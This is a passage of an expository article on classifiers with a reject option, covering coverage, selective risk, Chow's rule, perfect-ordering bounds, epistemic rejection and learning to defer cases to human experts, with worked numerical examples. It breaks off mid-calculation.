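# Classifiers that decline to predict, and the hard cases they leave to people

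## What it means for a classifier to decline a case

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scan "healthy" or "suspicious", or identify a handwritten mark as one of the ten digits. An ordinary classifier answers every time, even when its answer is little better than a guess. A classifier with a *reject option* can also withhold its answer, which is called *abstention*. Engineers usually want it to answer when it is likely to be right and to pass the remaining cases to someone else, most often a person. The cases on which it abstains are *declined*, and those on which its own answer stands are *accepted*. Older papers call abstention "rejection", while many newer ones call the whole arrangement *selective prediction*, or *selective classification* when the output is a class. If a named decision-maker, such as a doctor,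 then decides the declined case, the abstention is also a *deferral*.

### Score, threshold, coverage and selective risk

Suppose a screening programme takes 1,000 scans a month. A trained model reads each scan and produces one number for each class. The numbers are positive and add up to one, and the largest is the *confidence score*. A scan with 0.98 for "healthy" and 0.02 for "suspicious" scores 0.98, and a scan with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55. The programme sets a threshold, say 0.90. It accepts the model's result for every scan that scores at least 0.90, and a doctor reads the others.

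If 800 of the 1,000 scans clear the threshold, the model's *coverage*, the share of all cases it accepts, is 80%. If the model misread 24 of those 800 scans, its *selective risk*, the error rate on accepted cases, is 3%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave these notions their standard form. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps a case x to a class. The selection function g maps the same case to 1 or 0. Where g(x) = 1, the output is f(x); where g(x) = 0, the classifier abstains. Coverage is the average value of g over the whole population of cases, and selective risk is the average loss on accepted cases:

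coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here Y is the true class, E is the average over the population, and the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers don't have the whole population, so they estimate both quantities from a sample of cases with known answers.

The score only has to rank the cases by how likely the model is to be right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, make this point about the largest-output score described above, which they call the softmax response. Some researchers object to reading such outputs as probabilities, and a model may well be right on far fewer than 98% of the scans it scores at 0.98. This doesn't harm the selection as long as the model is right more often on scans with higher scores. An ideal score would rank every wrong answer below every right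 one, though no real score achieves this.

Moving the threshold trades coverage against risk. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at each level of coverage, showing every trade-off that a given model and score allow. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish several ways to choose a point on the curve. A hospital can fix the highest error rate it will tolerate on accepted scans, then accept as many as possible. It can instead fix the coverage, perhaps because its doctors can read only 200 scans a month, and minimise the error on the scans the model accepts. Or it can assign a penalty to each abstention and each error and minimise the total. Penalties are often the hardest of these figures to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of trying to quantify the harm when an autopilot disengages.

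Their own method starts with a target error rate. It sorts a labelled sample by confidence score and looks for the score above which to accept cases, halving the search range at each step. At each trial threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and uses the binomial distribution to compute the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If this upper bound is below the target, the search tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used a network that misclassified about 6.5% of all pictures and set a target of 1%. The classifier accepted 78.6% of the test pictures and misclassified 0.92% of those. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the sample, which may no longer be true after a hospital replaces its scanners.

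### Origins

The idea comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957) looked for the best possible character recogniser, given the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise, and assigned separate weights to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. In 1970 he published a rejection rule that gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out how rejections change the bounds on a classifier's error. Over the following decades most researchers added a reject mechanism to one learning method at a time. The general theory dates from 2010, when El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. They began with noise-free problems, in which some rule available to the learner classifies every case correctly. Wiener and El-Yaniv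 (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for at least 98% of accepted pictures, at a coverage of almost 60%. Their method added a threshold to a network that was already trained. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained the predictor and selection function together, so that the network specialises in the cases it will accept.

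### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A model can be at risk of misclassifying a case for two different reasons. An *ambiguous* case lies near the boundary between classes. For example, a shadow on a scan may resemble shadows in the training data that proved cancerous about half the time. An *unfamiliar* case lies far from anything in the training data, such as a child's scan when the model learned only from adults' scans. Researchers call declining the first kind ambiguity rejection and declining the second kind novelty rejection.

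*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity to two sources that more training data of the same kind will not remove. The classes may overlap, so that identical inputs sometimes belong to different classes, often because the input lacks a feature that would tell them apart. The model may also belong to the wrong family. For example, a model that can draw only straight boundaries will keep making mistakes along a curved one. Ruggieri and Pugnana define ambiguity rejection more narrowly, tying it to inherent randomness in the classes. If the classes overlap, a doctor who looks at the same image faces the same ambiguity, but if the model's boundary has the wrong shape, the image may be enough for the doctor to decide.

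Unfamiliar cases have more varied causes. A training set never contains every situation, sensors break, populations change, and attackers construct inputs to mislead a model.

A low confidence score is mainly a sign of ambiguity. Most common classifiers learn only how the class depends on the input, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a model holds no information about which inputs are common and which are rare. It can therefore give a confident answer on a scan unlike any in its training data, because the scan falls far from the boundary between classes. To catch unfamiliar cases, developers need a component that models the inputs themselves, for instance by measuring how many training examples lie close to the new one. That component can miss ambiguous cases, since an ambiguous scan may lie close to many training examples. A model of inputs and classes together could in principle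 detect both kinds, but it is difficult to estimate when each input has many features, as an image does. The cases that reach the doctor therefore depend on the kind of rejector the developers chose, as well as on the scans.

### Three senses of "hard"

People often call declined cases hard, which can mean three things. A case is hard for the model, or hard for a person, if that model or person is likely to get it wrong. It is undecidable from the available information if that information does not settle the answer, so even the best possible rule would sometimes fail. Statisticians call the error that remains under the best possible rule *irreducible noise*.

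An early system for reading forms provides examples of all three. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a digit reader at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that flagged low-confidence digits for human typists. The system cut each line of handwriting into single characters and then classified each piece. In one case it cut a 4 into two fragments and read them as a 6 and a 1. The digit was hard for the model only because of the bad cut, and anyone who looks at the form can see that it is a 4. In another case the writer had formed a 3 so badly that it looked like an 8 to both the network and a human reader. Garris and Wilson also note that no human can read some handwriting, so the typist can only mark it illegible.

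The split 4 shows that difficulty for the model implies neither of the other two. If the information leaves the answer open, though, the model and a person working from that same information will both err at some rate. But the two often have different information, and whether a case is undecidable depends on whose information is meant. The malformed 3 stood in a field whose digits were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network received one cropped character at a time, while a typist who could see the whole field could guess the missing digit from its neighbours. Likewise, a doctor may have last year's scan or be able to order a further test. Ruggieri and Pugnana give additional test results as their example of information that a human expert can use and a model cannot.

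The confidence score does not distinguish between these possibilities. A badly positioned scan that any doctor could read and a scan of a tumour too small for the scanner to resolve can both score 0.55.

### The accounting identity

One fact about declined cases follows from arithmetic alone. Let e be the model's error rate if it had to answer every case, c its coverage, and r its error rate on accepted cases. Let d be the error rate that it would have had on the declined cases, had its suppressed answers stood. Each of the model's errors falls either among the accepted cases or among the declined ones, so

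e = c·r + (1 − c)·d

and therefore

d = (e − c·r) / (1 − c)

In the screening programme, suppose the model would misread 10% of all scans. With c = 80% and r = 3%, the formula gives (0.10 − 0.024) / 0.20 = 0.38. Of the 1,000 scans, the model would misread 100. The 800 accepted scans include 24 of these mistakes, so the other 76 are among the 200 scans that go to the doctor. The model would therefore misread 38% of the doctor's scans, nearly four times its overall rate.

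Rearranging the identity isolates the effect of the selection:

d − e = (e − r) · c / (1 − c)

When the error rate on accepted cases, r, is below the overall rate, e, the error rate on declined cases, d, is above e by (e − r) multiplied by c / (1 − c). At 80% coverage the multiplier is 4, so an error rate seven points lower on accepted scans means one twenty-eight points higher on declined scans. At 95% coverage the multiplier is 19. If the score were worthless and the threshold picked scans at random, r and d would both equal e.

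The identity also limits the error rate on the declined cases. With a perfect score, the model would make no mistakes on the 800 accepted scans. All 100 misreadings would be among the 200 declined scans, so the model would still have read half of those correctly.

Garris and Wilson's measurements allow the same calculation on real data. Their network classified digits from 2,100 forms, and they recorded its accuracy on accepted digits as they raised the threshold. When it declined nothing, it misclassified 5.9% of digits. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures using the identity.

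| Share of digits declined | Model's error on accepted digits | Model's error on declined digits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 63% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 40% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 11% |

The network would always misread the declined digits more often than average, but their error rate falls as the threshold rises. Going from 10% declined to 20% sends the typists another tenth of the digits, of which the network would have misread about 9%. Going from 20% to 50% sends them another three tenths, of which the network would have misread only about 2%, well under its overall rate. A cautious threshold therefore sends people mostly cases that the model had right. The ratio of d to e, which some researchers use to grade a rejector, falls from almost 11 in the first row to under 2 in the last. For this reason, Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using it to compare systems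 that decline different shares of cases.

All the rates must refer to the same population of cases, and e must belong to the same predictor that produced r. The second condition matters for systems such as SelectiveNet, whose training concentrates on the cases the network will accept. Such a network may do worse than an ordinary one when forced to answer every case, so using the ordinary network's e would give the wrong d.

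The identity has no term for the doctor, so its arithmetic is the same however well the doctor reads the declined scans. The 38% is the error rate the model would have had on those scans if it had answered. The doctor may get nearly all of them right if most are like the split 4, but may do no better than the model would have done if most are like the malformed 3.

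## Theory: why the declined cases are those the model would most often get wrong

The accounting identity relates the error rate on declined cases to the error rate on accepted ones, but doesn't explain why they should differ. The explanation comes from how a designer should decide when the classifier abstains.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule of 1970 compares two costs on each case. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost d. (This d is a price and has nothing to do with the error rate d in the identity.) Suppose that the designer knows the true probability of each class given the input x, and call the largest of these probabilities p(x). The best answer is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). Answering therefore costs 1 − p(x) on average, while abstaining always costs d. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p(x) is greater than d, which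 gives the rule:

abstain when p(x) < 1 − d

The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases, so choosing the option with the smaller loss each time also gives the smallest total. If the two losses are equal, either choice will do. With two classes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so a classifier has no reason to abstain if the loss for abstaining is 0.5 or more. Where some errors are worse than others, as a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, the expected loss of the best answer replaces 1 − p(x).

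Under this rule, the model's chance of error is above d, the penalty for abstaining, on every declined case and at most d on every accepted case. The penalty therefore always lies between the average error rates of the two groups. This holds for any data, because the rule selects cases by their chance of error.

### A worked example

Suppose that a blood test returns a single number x, and that half the patients are ill. Readings from ill patients follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and readings from healthy patients follow one with mean −1 and the same variance. At any reading x, the density for ill patients is e^(2x) times the density for healthy ones. The probability of illness is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), and the probability of the likelier class is

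p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

The best classifier predicts "ill" when a patient's reading x is positive and "healthy" when it is negative. If it makes a prediction for every patient, it is wrong about ill patients with negative readings and healthy patients with positive ones, who together make up 15.9% of all patients.

If an abstention costs 0.2, the classifier should abstain when p(x) is below 0.8, that is, when |x| is below ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. About 33% of patients have such readings. The classifier accepts but misclassifies the 4.5% of patients whose readings are at least 0.69 on the wrong side of zero. Dividing by the 67% of patients it accepts gives a selective risk of 6.8%. The classifier would have misclassified another 11.3% of all patients, all in the declined third, where its error rate would have been 34%. Abstaining lowers the average cost per patient from 0.159 to 0.112.

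The same calculation for other prices gives the following figures.

| Cost of abstaining | Share declined | Error on accepted cases | Error on declined cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 6.8% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9.7% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 12.7% | 45% |

The classifier declines the readings nearest zero, where the two distributions overlap most. As the penalty for abstaining rises, it declines a narrower band of readings, and the error rate it would have within that band approaches 50%.

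Suppose a doctor decides the third of cases that the classifier declines, but sees only x. At each reading, the more likely class has probability p(x), so any answer is wrong with probability at least 1 − p(x). Averaged over the declined readings, that minimum is 34%, however skilled she is. If she matches it, the total error rate stays at 15.9%. She can improve on the classifier only by using information other than x.

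Suppose there is a second blood test that is as accurate as the first, and that among patients of the same class its errors are unrelated to the first test's. A doctor who sees both readings and combines them in the best way errs on about 14% of the declined patients, and the overall error rate of model and doctor together falls from 15.9% to 9.3%. The declined patients are still harder for her than average, since she would err on only 7.9% of all patients if she had both readings for everyone. A doctor who sees only the second reading errs on 15.9% of the declined patients, the same rate as on other patients, because her errors are unrelated to the model's. Real doctors usually look at much the same evidence as the model, so they are more like the doctor with both readings.

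### Fixing the risk or the coverage instead of the cost

Designers who can't set a penalty for abstaining can fix the selective risk or the coverage instead. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that these two problems and Chow's share one class of optimal rules. An optimal rule uses the best classifier, accepts every case where the chance of a wrong answer is below a threshold, and declines every case where it is above. Franc and Prusa had already shown this for Chow's problem and the fixed-risk problem in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, with a formula linking the abstention penalty to the target risk.

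We can show by an exchange argument that the optimal rule must be a threshold on the chance of error. Suppose a rule accepts some cases with a 30% chance of error and declines equally many with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups leaves the coverage unchanged and lowers the selective risk, so the rule was not optimal. Once no such swap remains, no accepted case has a higher chance of error than any declined one. In the blood-test example, an abstention cost of 0.2, a target risk of 6.8% and a coverage of 67% all lead to the same rule, which declines readings within 0.69 of zero.

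A target risk limits the average error rate over the cases a classifier accepts, so the highest chance of error it accepts on a single case is above the target. A classifier with a target of 6.8% accepts readings with up to a 20% chance of error, because the much safer readings further from zero bring the average down. If a hospital sets a 1% target, some accepted scans can therefore have more than a 1% chance of error.

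When cases tie at the threshold, the rule may have to choose among them at random. Suppose that among 1,000 scans, 700 each have a 2% chance of error, 200 have a 10% chance and 100 have a 40% chance, and that the doctors can read 200. The model must accept 800 scans, so it takes the 700 safest and half of the middle group. The scans in that group all have the same chance of error, so the optimal rule accepts each with probability one half. A doctor may therefore read one scan while the model reads another with the same chance of error.

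Franc and colleagues also proved that the threshold is optimal for any fixed classifier, however poor, if the designer uses that classifier's own chance of error on each case. Even a bad model would then decline the cases it most often gets wrong. In practice nobody knows this chance, so developers need a score that ranks the cases in the same order. Franc and colleagues gave two ways to learn such a score from examples. One predicts the classifier's loss on each case, and the other directly minimises an approximation to the area under the risk-coverage curve.

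### The perfect-ordering bound

Since real scores put some cases in the wrong order, it helps to have a standard for measuring the shortfall. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a *perfect-ordering bound*. Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers every case, and c its coverage. The highest possible accuracy on the accepted cases is

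1, if c is at most a

a / c, if c is greater than a

The formula comes from counting correct predictions. If the model reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, someone who already had the answers could accept those 900 first and make no errors up to 90% coverage. At 95% coverage, the accepted set would contain all 900 correct readings and 50 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 94.7%. The *selective classification gap* is the difference between this bound and the model's accuracy at the same coverage. The screening programme with 80% coverage and a 3% selective risk has a gap of three percentage points.

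The gap splits exactly into two parts. Let q(x) be the probability that the model's answer on input x is right. The bound orders cases by realised correctness, that is, by whether each answer turned out right or wrong. A score computed from x can at best order them by q(x). Adding and subtracting the accuracy that this best possible score would give produces

gap = (bound − accuracy with cases ordered by q) + (accuracy with cases ordered by q − actual accuracy)

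The first bracket is the loss from being unable to foresee how uncertain cases will turn out. The second is the ranking error, the loss from failing to rank cases in order of q. Neither can be negative. In the blood-test example, p(x) orders the readings perfectly, so the ranking error is zero and the first bracket accounts for the entire 6.8-point gap. The classifier and its score fall well short of the bound even though both are optimal.

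At the other extreme, the input always determines the label. Each answer is then certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so q(x) is always 1 or 0 and the first bracket is zero. Any remaining gap is ranking error. A crude model may still make many mistakes, but a good enough score could be used to identify them all.

The proof in Rabanser and Papernot's appendix uses a different argument for the bound, which fails when there is noise because it assumes that the model is certain to be right on at least a fraction *a* of all cases. In the blood-test example, *a* is 84%, but the model is never certain to be right. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), derives the bound by counting correct answers, an argument that holds with or without noise.

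### Five sources of shortfall

Rabanser and Papernot go on to bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- *Irreducible noise* is the average chance that even the best possible rule errs on an accepted case.
- The *approximation* term is meant to capture a limited model, one that departs from the best possible rule on accepted cases.
- *Ranking error* is the second bracket of the exact split.
- *Finite samples* add a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many.
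- *Optimisation and shift* covers training that stops short of the best available model, and new cases that come from a different population.

The last category also includes smaller practical errors, such as the error from setting the threshold on a limited sample. With 1,000 validation cases and a target coverage of 80%, coverage on new cases will typically differ from the target by about one percentage point.

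The printed formula for the approximation term appears to contain a mistake. For two classes, 0 and 1, let η(x) be the true probability of class 1. The formula averages the absolute difference between q(x) and η(x) over the accepted cases, where q(x) equals η(x) if the model predicts class 1 and 1 − η(x) if it predicts class 0. Take a case whose true probability of class 1 is 0.1. The best possible classifier predicts class 0 and is right with probability 0.9, but the formula gives a difference of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a classifier that wrongly predicts class 1, it gives a difference of zero.

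The mistake also breaks the inequality. Suppose η(x) is 0.1 for every case and the model always predicts class 1. Its accuracy is 10%. At 10% coverage the bound is 100%, so the gap is 90 points. The noise term is 0.1, the printed approximation term is zero, and the ranking error is zero because the model is equally likely to be right on every case. With unlimited data and no shift, the terms add up to only 10 points.

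The inequality holds if the printed term is replaced with the amount by which q(x) falls short of the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The new term is zero for the best possible classifier, whichever class it predicts, and it is 0.8 in the example, which restores the missing 80 points. But with this change the noise and approximation terms add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed, so the inequality would hold even without the ranking term. The five terms are a useful list of what can go wrong, but unlike the two-bracket split, they do not divide the gap into shares.

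### What the experiments found

Rabanser and Papernot varied the sources one at a time. To vary the noise, they generated points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and increased the scatter until the crescents overlapped. They also tested networks on the photographs in the CIFAR collections whose labels people disputed most. In both experiments, accuracy at a given coverage fell as the noise rose. Disputed labels are an imperfect stand-in for irreducible noise, since people can also disagree through carelessness.

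To study the model and the score together, they trained three image networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tried four confidence scores on each. The plain score is the largest class probability. *Temperature scaling* adjusts the plain score after training to match observed accuracy more closely. *Self-adaptive training* relabels uncertain examples during training. A *deep ensemble* averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. The table, with figures from Rabanser's thesis, gives the gap averaged over all coverage levels and, in brackets, the calibration error, which is the average difference between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

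| Confidence score | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

The choice of network made the largest difference. With the plain score, the small network fell an average of 8.6 points short of its bound, while ResNet-18 fell 3.3 points short, even though the bound already allows for the small network's lower accuracy. Going from ResNet-18 to the larger WideResNet-50 brought almost no further improvement.

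Temperature scaling cut the small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, but the gap barely changed because the selection uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a correction turns every 0.98 into 0.90, every 0.90 into 0.75, and so on, without changing the order. The 20% of scans with the lowest scores would be the same as before, and so would the declined scans at any other coverage. A hospital that kept its threshold at a fixed number, however, would decline more scans after the correction.

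Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can change the order of cases by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. In the first case, both other classes score 1 below the top class. In the second, one scores only 0.1 below it and the other scores 3 below. Without scaling, the confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512, so the classifier accepts the first case before the second. Dividing the raw scores by 3 reverses the order, with confidence scores of 0.411 and 0.428. Such reversals require closely matched patterns of raw scores, so they affect few pairs of cases.

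The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter for the small network and by about a sixth for the largest. Its five members can disagree about cases that a single network scores equally, which moves cases up or down the order. But an ensemble also changes some of the answers, so the improvement may not come entirely from better ordering. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of the gap interact in this way.

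They also tested for ranking error more directly, by training a small second network to predict from the main network's internal features whether its answer was wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the features contain useful information that the score doesn't capture. On CIFAR-10, the second network had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100, it had a large advantage over the plain and temperature-scaled scores, and the advantage was larger still on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of cars in 196 classes. The ensemble's score was the only one that the second network improved on little in all three collections. So on the harder collections, a better score could have correctly ranked some of the cases that the plain score misplaced.

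The gap between accuracy and the bound also widened when the test data differed from the training data. On digitally corrupted photographs, it grew with the severity of the corruption. It also grew when a model trained to detect cancer in tissue images received images from a different hospital.

### Where the declined cases are not the hardest

A classifier with an imperfect score can accept errors that it should decline. Even an optimal rule accepts some errors. In the blood-test example, 28% of all the mistakes are among the accepted readings, because some ill patients have thoroughly healthy-looking results and nothing in x would reveal the error. Other accepted errors come from the model, and a better model would avoid them. Rabanser demonstrates this with 1,000 points of one class clustered around the origin and a single point of the other class far to one side. He trained classifiers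 with and without differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model. Without it, the classifier got the outlying point right. At all three levels of privacy it got the point wrong, and the stronger the privacy, the more confident it was in the wrong class. A classifier could misread a patient with a rare disease in the same way, and its high confidence would keep the case from being passed to a doctor.

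When coverage is fixed, each hard case the model wrongly accepts sends an easier one to a person. If a model must accept 800 of 1,000 scans, and a poor score places 50 difficult scans among them, then 50 easier scans that it should have accepted go to the doctor instead. Errors on the difficult scans then go unnoticed, and the doctor spends time on scans the model would have read correctly.

Misordering can also be deliberate. Rabanser describes an attack called Mirage, which trains a model to give low confidence to inputs in a chosen region while leaving its predicted classes unchanged. A lender could use it to decline applicants it doesn't want to serve and blame the model's uncertainty. These cases need not be hard for the model or for people.

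Developers can check for misordering before they deploy a system. Raising the threshold declines the cases that scored just above the old one, and this improves accuracy on the remaining accepted cases only if the model was less accurate on the newly declined cases than on the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) states two conditions on the score, one for individual cases and one for ranges of scores. The paper describes them as little more than a requirement that confidence "means what it should", but useful because they are easy to test. For the condition on individual cases, developers compute the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out data. For the condition on ranges, they sort the cases into bands by score and check whether the model is less accurate on any band than on the one below it. If it is, a threshold between the two bands would decline the more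 accurate band and accept the less accurate one.

### Abstaining because of too little data

Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, but a trained model only estimates them, and the estimates can be far off where there were few training examples. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only because of uncertainty from a lack of data, which they call *epistemic*, and not because of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise that more data would not remove.

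The method starts from *regret*, the learned predictor's extra loss compared with an ideal predictor that uses the true probabilities. The penalty for answering a case is its expected regret, and the penalty for abstaining is fixed. As in Chow's rule, the predictor abstains when the penalty for answering is higher.

To estimate the regret, they use Bayesian learning, which keeps a whole range of models that fit the training data, each weighted by its plausibility, instead of a single one. The predictor averages the class probabilities over these models and answers with the class that has the highest average. When an error costs 1, the uncertainty about a case divides as follows:

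total uncertainty = 1 − (largest average probability)

epistemic part = (average of each model's largest probability) − (largest average probability)

The aleatoric part is the remainder. Three invented scans show how the parts can differ.

| Probability of "suspicious" under the plausible models | Confidence | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 under every model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
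| 0.95 under half the weight, 0.05 under the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 under 80% of the weight, 0 under the rest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The top two scans have the same confidence score, so a threshold on confidence treats them alike. On the top scan, every model rates the two answers about equally likely, and nobody working from that image alone could do better than a coin toss. On the middle scan, each model rates one answer much more likely than the other, but the models differ on which one. If they are right that the image nearly settles the question, an ideal reader would err on it only 5% of the time.

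With an abstention penalty of 0.1, the epistemic rule declines the middle and bottom scans and accepts the top one, so it accepts a scan with a 50% chance of error and declines one with a 20% chance. The rule declines the cases where more knowledge would help most, which are not necessarily the ones the model would most often get wrong.

Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs cluster around 0, but the noise in the outcome is smallest near −8. If abstaining carried a penalty of 1 in squared error, an ideal predictor based on the true probabilities would answer only for inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, where fewer than one input in 1,000 falls. A learner trained on ten examples would have almost no data there. The epistemic rule declines inputs far from the training data and accepts those near 0 despite the noise, which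 would cause errors even for the ideal predictor.

In simulations with a cubic curve and 3,000 trials, the epistemic rule gave the lowest average regret at every size of training set, as expected of a rule that minimises regret. When data were scarce, a rule based on total uncertainty performed almost identically, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. As the training set grew, that rule behaved increasingly like one based on noise alone. So the more data a classifier has learned from, the more its low-confidence cases tend to be ones where the input doesn't determine the correct label.

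Franc and Paplham tested only simulated problems in which they could compute every quantity exactly, and large neural networks would need approximations. The epistemic part is an estimate, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes grading such estimates by how well they identify the regret that actually occurs. The estimates also depend on the range of models considered. If every plausible model makes the same mistake on a scan unlike any in the training data, their predictions agree and the epistemic part is small. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) adds three formulations to the standard ones for inputs from entirely outside the training population, one based on costs, one on true-positive and false-positive rates, and one on precision and recall.

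When the epistemic part of the uncertainty is large and the aleatoric part is small, the answer is probably in the image, but the model has not learned to find it. A doctor may well have learned to, as when a model trained on adults passes a child's scan to a paediatric radiologist. But a scan of a very rare condition may be as unfamiliar to the doctor as to the model, even if someone who had seen the condition before could diagnose it from the image.

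## Theory: when handing a case to a person helps

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. But if a doctor decides the case, the penalty depends partly on her chance of error, which varies from case to case. The scans a model misreads most often are therefore not always the ones it should hand over.

### The comparative rule

For a case x, let m(x) be the probability that the model's answer is right and h(x) the probability that the person's answer is right. Let k be the cost of asking the person, on a scale where an error costs 1. Letting the model answer costs 1 − m(x) on average, and deferring costs 1 − h(x) + k. Deferring is cheaper when

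h(x) − m(x) > k

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that with k = 0 and the best possible classifier, this rule gives the lowest error rate that model and person can reach together. Both probabilities are averages over cases that look the same to the model. The person may have further information, but the system can't use it when deciding whether to ask her.

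Suppose that 1,000 scans fall into three groups, and that the doctor has time to read 100 of them.

| Scans | Model right | Doctor right | Errors avoided by deferring the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred scans | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 100 badly positioned scans | 80% | 97% | 17 |
| 800 routine scans | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The model alone would make 73 errors. A threshold on confidence sends the doctor the blurred scans, where she does no better than the model, so the total stays at 73. Sending her the badly positioned scans instead cuts the total to 56. When her time is limited, it is best to defer the cases where her advantage over the model, h(x) − m(x), is largest.

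Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced *learning to defer*, or training a system to make this comparison. Their example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should hand over cases more readily than it would based on its own uncertainty alone.

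They also proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case. Chow's penalty for abstaining is then d = 1 − h + k, and a threshold on confidence is optimal. In the blood-test example, a doctor who sees only a second, equally accurate reading is right 84.1% of the time, whatever the first reading was. If asking her adds no penalty (k = 0), the classifier should defer when p(x) is below 0.841. It then defers on about 40% of patients, and the overall error rate falls from 15.9% to 9.7%.

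The threshold also picks the right cases if the doctor's accuracy falls along with the model's but more slowly, because the difference h(x) − m(x) then keeps growing as confidence drops. In the table, the doctor's accuracy falls by 42 points between the badly positioned scans and the blurred ones, compared with 25 for the model, so the scans with the lowest confidence are the wrong ones to send.

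Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) consider errors of unequal cost in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They calculate the cost of a deferral as the cost of the review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of the error. They also derive a break-even price for a review by dividing the saving from the errors the model avoids by deferring by the number of deferred cases.

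For example, suppose a missed tumour counts as a loss of 100 units and a false alarm as a loss of 5. A model that classifies all 1,000 scans misses 5 tumours and raises 50 false alarms, for a total loss of 750. If it defers 200 scans, it misses 2 tumours and raises 10 false alarms, for a loss of 250. Deferral therefore helps if each review adds a loss of less than 500/200 = 2.5 units. The formula assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If she misses one tumour and raises 20 false alarms on the deferred scans, her errors add a loss of 200 units, and the break-even point drops to 1.5 units per review.

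### Two identities for the team

Let c be the coverage. Write M_A for the model's accuracy on the accepted cases and H_A for the accuracy that the person would have had on them. Write M_D and H_D for the same two quantities on the declined cases. Then

model alone = c·M_A + (1 − c)·M_D

person alone = c·H_A + (1 − c)·H_D

team = c·M_A + (1 − c)·H_D

Subtracting one line from another gives two identities:

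team − person alone = c · (M_A − H_A)

team − model alone = (1 − c) · (H_D − M_D)

The team and the person alone give the same answers on declined cases, so they can differ only on accepted cases, which the model answers without showing them to the person. The team and the model alone differ only on declined cases. To beat both, a team needs a model that is better than the person on accepted cases and a person who is better than the model on declined ones. This reasoning assumes that the person would answer a declined case the same way if she were reading every case, but experiments have found that people's accuracy can change once they know that a model has deferred.

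A common mistake in forecasting a team's accuracy is to use the person's average in place of H_D. Suppose that doctors are right on 96% of all scans, made up of 100% of the 80% that the model accepts and 80% of the 20% that it declines. The model is right on 97% of the scans it accepts. Using the doctors' average gives

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 96.8%

which looks better than the doctors alone. But on the declined scans the doctors are right only 80% of the time, so the true figure is

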